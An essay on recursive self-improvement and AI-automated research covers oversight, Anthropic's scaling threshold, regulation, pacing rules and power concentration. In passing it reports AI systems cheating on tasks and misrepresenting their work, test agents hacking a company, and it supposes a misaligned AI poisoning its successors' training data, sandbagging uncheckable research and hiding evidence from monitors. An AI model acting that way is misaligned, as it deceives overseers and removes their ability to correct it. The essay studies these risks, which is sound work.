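Developers can also oversee models without checking every result, by having a person or another AI read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or deception. But Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. This is a bad time to lose this evidence, because laboratories are handing over more research to their models.

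Using AI to oversee AI is the natural response, and it may be the only one that can keep up. But Chan and colleagues call doing this reliably an unsolved problem. They report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, all serious faults in a system meant to oversee others. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which shows that a leading laboratory can lose control of its systems even while people still do much of the research.

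Chan and colleagues worry most that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors through the training data it writes for them or the tests it designs. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also warns that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the later ones. This would be the goal preservation Omohundro described, but with the wrong goals. It also undermines the calculation in which a 20% chance of repair kept the aims intact 95% of the time, because a system trying to protect its goals would hide the evidence and lower the chance of repair.

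### Could AI do the alignment research?

The same AI systems that speed up capabilities research could also speed up alignment research by looking for flaws in new models, designing better training methods and checking far more of each other's work than people can. If each generation improved the methods for aligning the next, the risk of losing the intended aims might fall with each handover. If that risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each time, the aims would have about a 90% chance of surviving, no matter how many handovers followed.

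The best-known evidence is the April 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents beat two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a strong one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people may one day face in supervising AI systems cleverer than themselves. The weak model answers questions, often wrongly, and the strong model learns from those answers. Ideally, the strong model learns the intended task without copying the mistakes.

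As a formula, the agents' score was:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak supervision} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one gets 80% after training on correct answers. Under weak supervision, the strong model would score 64.6% if it closed 23% of that gap, as with the human researchers' method, and 79.4% if it closed 97%, as with the agents'.

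The agents' success is impressive, despite the method's trouble with full-scale models. But computing their score requires the correct answers, which people won't have when they supervise a system cleverer than they are. So alignment research is hardest to verify when people most need it to work.

A laboratory can partly work around this problem by taking questions whose answers people can check, developing a method without using those answers, and then checking whether the method worked. It can also deliberately plant a flaw in a model and see whether its AI inspectors find it. Both tests are good at catching honest mistakes, but they are weaker against a system that can tell when it is being tested, or against flaws that nobody has thought to plant. An AI researcher that is itself misaligned could do excellent work on every problem with a checkable answer and poor work on the rest.

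A lot of useful alignment research, such as finding bugs in monitoring software or reproducing a known failure to see what caused it, doesn't have this problem. Chan and colleagues suggest that in largely digital fields, such as computer security, AI could improve defences as fast as it creates risks. But the parts of alignment research that need human judgement would still limit its speed. If people have to do 20% of the work in alignment and only 5% in capabilities, AI can make alignment research at most five times as fast and capabilities research up to twenty times as fast. A laboratory could make up some of the difference by giving alignment a much larger share of its automated researchers and chips while people can still check the results.

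## Who would decide how far and how fast it goes?

For now, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how far and how fast to go, and how much of their computing goes to safety. Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). The company has also written down how much AI would have to speed up its progress before it needed stronger safeguards. In November it announced that it had reached that point.

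### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a capability threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider its models to have crossed it in either of two cases:

1. The models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
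2. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. For example, if compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two, so the doubled rate would be 81-fold a year.

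To meet the threshold, the new rate has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. It also has to be double the fastest rate Anthropic sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Suppose its models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, but would now gain only 5 without AI because the remaining problems are harder. If AI keeps the gain at 10, the pace is double what it would otherwise have been, but the threshold isn't met because 10 isn't double the earlier rate. Anthropic made this explicit in July, arguing that a steady pace might continue instead of accelerating.

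That was the second time in five months that Anthropic had reworded the threshold. Readers could have taken the February version to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic (2026) clarified it in April. Rewording a limit as you approach it looks bad, and the July change ruled out one way of crossing it. But the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and METR's wide range of estimates for the speed-up suggests it is right.

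### What happened when Anthropic crossed it

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the second filing, which bases the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

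Using a forecast makes sense because safeguards take time to build, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, reports Toby Ord's argument that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord thinks the published scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If he is right, the case that the threshold has been crossed depends heavily on forecasts and on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

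Under the policy, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research at this threshold into protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own attempts to break its safeguards, and publish the results with a review by at least one outside expert.

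Some of this had started before November. The security projects were under way by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company finished its work on breaking its own safeguards. But when Rodriguez wrote, just after the announcement, Anthropic had said only that it was evaluating the implications. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company was considering policy changes to preserve human control. It didn't expect to be able to safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

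Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, in 2023, the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, but it had been weaker than many people thought. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary published the same day, points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

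Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them.

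That leaves out the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but does not commit to it.

Anthropic has nevertheless moved the pretraining of its next advanced model from November to January, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The delay of at least six weeks is meant to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. With progress at twice the old pace, six weeks equals about three months of earlier progress, so the delay is small but not trivial.

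### Why rivalry weakens restraint

Anthropic defends its weaker commitments by arguing that total risk depends on what every developer does. If one pauses and the others don't, it says, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose there are five developers. Four are careless, and each has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The fifth is careful and has a 1% chance. If the risks are independent, what the careful developer achieves by stopping depends on how the others respond:

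| What the careful developer does | How the other four respond | Chance of a catastrophe that year |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | Each stays at 3% | 12.4% |
| Stops | Each stays at 3% | 11.5% |
| Stops | Each takes more risks (3.5%) | 13.3% |
| Stops | Each slows down and takes fewer risks (2%) | 7.8% |
| Continues | Each becomes equally careful (1%) | 4.9% |

Stopping barely helps if the other developers ignore it. In the last and best outcome in the table, the careful developer stays in the race and persuades the rest to copy it. Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

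Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this makes its competitors race faster. He thinks even its best practices are woefully inadequate. In the table's terms, he believes Anthropic's presence raises the risk from the other four. Neither side has measured how competitors respond, and every developer that considers itself the careful one can use Anthropic's argument to justify continuing.

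Anthropic also faces financial pressure to keep releasing models. More than 80% of its revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so a long delay between models could be very expensive. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures might make it progress more slowly than less cautious rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Wang and Soni note that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

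### What the law covers

GovAI reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act build on company frameworks such as Anthropic's. But companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, and the law is weak on internal use. Chan and colleagues examined the reporting rules in the two state laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and concluded that current rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which measurements to report.

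A company could therefore automate much of its research with a model it never sells, and regulators might not learn how much faster it was progressing. This is plausible, since half of the researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep such models for themselves.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company breaking its commitments could put the public at risk. He wants Congress to set minimum requirements that states can add to, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

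### Seeing inside the companies

Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, say governments should first find out what is happening. They suggest requiring companies to report a standard set of measurements to governments and outside auditors. These could include the share of research contributions that come from AI, how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how much chips, data and long training runs limit progress. Companies would also report how they decide to use a new model more widely in their own research, how they supervise it, and what has gone wrong.

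A company could still choose flattering measurements, so the proposal also includes independent evaluators who would either test models before the company uses them internally or work inside the company. Chan and colleagues compare this to the supervision of American banks and the inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants.

Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers work inside the company. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, says six of these researchers have the same access to its internal systems and safety practices as employees. A team that stays at the company can watch a speed-up in AI development as it happens, which an 11-week assessment such as METR's cannot do.

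Access doesn't give evaluators any power to act, though. They can embarrass a company with a critical finding, but they can't stop a training run. Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers of its risk reports publish their disagreements, but the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and an independent trust must also approve a report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as risky. In May 2026, for example, METR found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

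The Korea Times piece proposes rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under that law, managers of American public companies must assess their own controls over financial reporting, and many companies must have an independent auditor check them. A version for AI would cover critical safety controls.

Comparing the review of AI risk reports to financial auditing is useful but a little optimistic. Accountants have long-established standards for checking a company's books, whereas Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing AI risk reports. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture together plan to spend at least $2 billion over five years on expanding independent assessment. That may help create a profession, though its early members would get much of their money from a company they might have to criticise.

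### Slowing the loop

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: embedded outside evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will take the other two only if the whole industry does.

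In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed five rules for legislation, which InfoCom describes:

1. Companies assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as those of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties carry out mandatory tests.
3. Evaluators get the same access to companies as employees.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models.
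5. The authorities can block the training or use of a model if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

The fourth rule acts directly on the loop's generation time. Anthropic plans to try a shorter version itself, with a 14-day wait. If the wait is simply added to the time each generation takes, it has much more effect on a fast loop than on a slow one:

| Time per generation without a wait | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
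|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 3 months | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 month | 12.0 | 8.2 | 3.0 |

A 90-day wait would therefore limit AI to about four generations a year, even if it could design, train and test its successor in a day. The 14-day version would allow about 24, so it is better for testing the procedure than for preventing an intelligence explosion.

The real effect would be smaller than the table suggests, because the laboratory could continue its research with the previous model during the wait. The rule would also need a good definition of a more capable model. Without one, a company might make twenty small post-training updates without admitting that any of them was a new model. The wait would help only if people used it for something, such as finishing a six-week safety test they would otherwise have skipped.

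The fifth rule ties the pace to evidence rather than fixed dates. Chan and colleagues suggest similar conditions, such as requiring good monitoring of automated research before a company can continue, or limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period. They also suggest running some AI research systems on networks with no outside connection, and preparing ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre. A government could then stop a suspicious experiment without shutting down hospital software running in the same building.

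All of these conditions require someone to measure capabilities and safeguards well enough to compare them. Anthropic has needed three wordings just to define when its own progress has doubled, and a law would also have to withstand companies trying to get around it.

### How a lead could concentrate power

An intelligence explosion could give enormous power to whoever controlled it, even if the AI did exactly what they wanted. Chan and colleagues argue that countries, companies and branches of government can check one another only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A country with a modest lead in military research might turn it into a decisive one, for example in cyberwarfare. A company with secret access to a far better model could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

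Governments could also become less dependent on people. Someone who wants to seize power today needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did those jobs, far fewer people would have to cooperate.

The spread of technology might limit how much a leading developer could decide alone. Hürriyet Daily News cites an Epoch AI estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind closed ones on average. But if progress became ten times as fast and the gap stayed at four months, the followers would be more than three years behind, measured at today's pace. For followers to stay as close as they are now, the gap would have to shrink as progress sped up, and a leader that kept its best models secret could widen it.

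At Anthropic, a small group would hold much of this power. According to cash.ch's *IPO/KI-Firma Anthropic setzt Ausgabepreis auf 83 Dollar je Aktie hoch (Kreise)*, an independent trust chooses most of the board, and special shares guarantee the founders just over half the votes on everything else. People who buy ordinary shares have almost no say. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

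Anthropic recommends that AI companies have controls strong enough to stop even their own chief executives from using the companies' models to cause a catastrophe. But this is one of the recommendations that Anthropic says it can't promise to follow if other companies don't.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare early for a loss of checks and balances, since legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. They suggest requiring government AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens' groups access to AI that can help detect unlawful uses. They also recommend emergency plans for mass job losses and losing control of AI, and better defences against engineered diseases. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

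### Agreements between countries

A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead has a reason to act first. Chan and colleagues warn that such a country might threaten or take pre-emptive action. They recommend that countries share information about incidents, make clear how they would deter each other from scaling up automated research, and run war games to see how a crisis might develop.

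Amodei wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and do more to stop the theft or copying of American models. He argues that a bigger lead would give American companies room to be careful. Trump has used the same rivalry to argue for lighter rules, saying that strict ones might let China catch up.

Amodei's argument makes sense, but a lead doesn't provide much time. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and wait 90 days in every generation, while Chinese companies are otherwise just as fast and don't wait. The lead is gone after about two generations, or three if the wait is 60 days. A larger lead also gives China more reason to fear it, which could make the kind of conflict that worries Chan and colleagues more likely.

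An agreement to slow down would avoid this if each side could check that the other was complying. Recursive self-improvement is particularly hard to inspect because the software loop needs no new factories or chips. An inspector might count every chip in a data centre and still not know whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to run AI researchers. Until better methods of verification exist, a country would be relying heavily on its rival's word. Chan and colleagues recommend funding the development of such methods and increasing oversight of data centres that do automated research.

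### The case against restrictions

Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but writes only for himself in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, thinks the debate confuses two kinds of recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more or better versions of itself. Ironworkers used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for building more railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. (Recursive self-improvement in the wide sense includes both.)

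Ball opposes a ban on using AI to make better AI, but he supports laws worldwide to keep people in practical control of AI development. He would also require the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits.

He sees METR's findings at Anthropic as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified them. He points out that AI agents run on inference compute, which laboratories have expanded enormously, so the process still depends on how much money their owners can spend.

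That seems to describe late 2026 accurately, but it doesn't settle how much regulation is needed. Ball accepts that weak recursion could raise capabilities faster than ever over the next year or so and make AI considerably more dangerous. An intelligence explosion requires only enough help from AI, not strong recursion.

There is also no sharp line between the two kinds. People might first choose every experiment, then approve the AI's choices, then check one in ten, and finally read a monthly summary. A ban that covered weak recursion would have outlawed tools that finish a line of code. A rule that applied only once people had stopped making decisions would probably come too late. Most proposals fall between these extremes. The 60- to 90-day wait, for example, restricts AI as an input without banning it.

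Ball's best argument against restrictions is that safety work also depends on weak recursion. A rule that kept a new model out of all research for 90 days would delay its use for monitoring agents, finding security flaws and studying alignment. Lawmakers could exempt safety research, but Ball notes that research on alignment and on how models work can also make them more capable, so companies could use the exemption as a loophole.

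Delay also does harm outside the laboratory. Ball expects AI to bring a revolution in medicine fairly soon, and Chan and colleagues agree that an intelligence explosion could bring cures years or decades earlier. If a 90-day delay in AI progress postponed by 90 days a set of treatments that would save a million lives a year, about 250,000 more people would die.

But 250,000 people is about 0.003% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.003 percentage points. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has put the probability that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. If he means everyone, and the figure is 10%, the delay would need to remove only about 1/3,000 of that risk. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible, or that companies would waste the 90 days,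 would reasonably conclude that the delay isn't worth it.

Finally, a government could abuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues want governments to have such powers, but warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except its favourite. This would be especially dangerous during an intelligence explosion, because the favourite might never lose its lead. A fixed wait for every model above a published level of capability leaves less room for favouritism than a power to block individual training runs, but it is also less useful if a particular model turns out to be dangerous.
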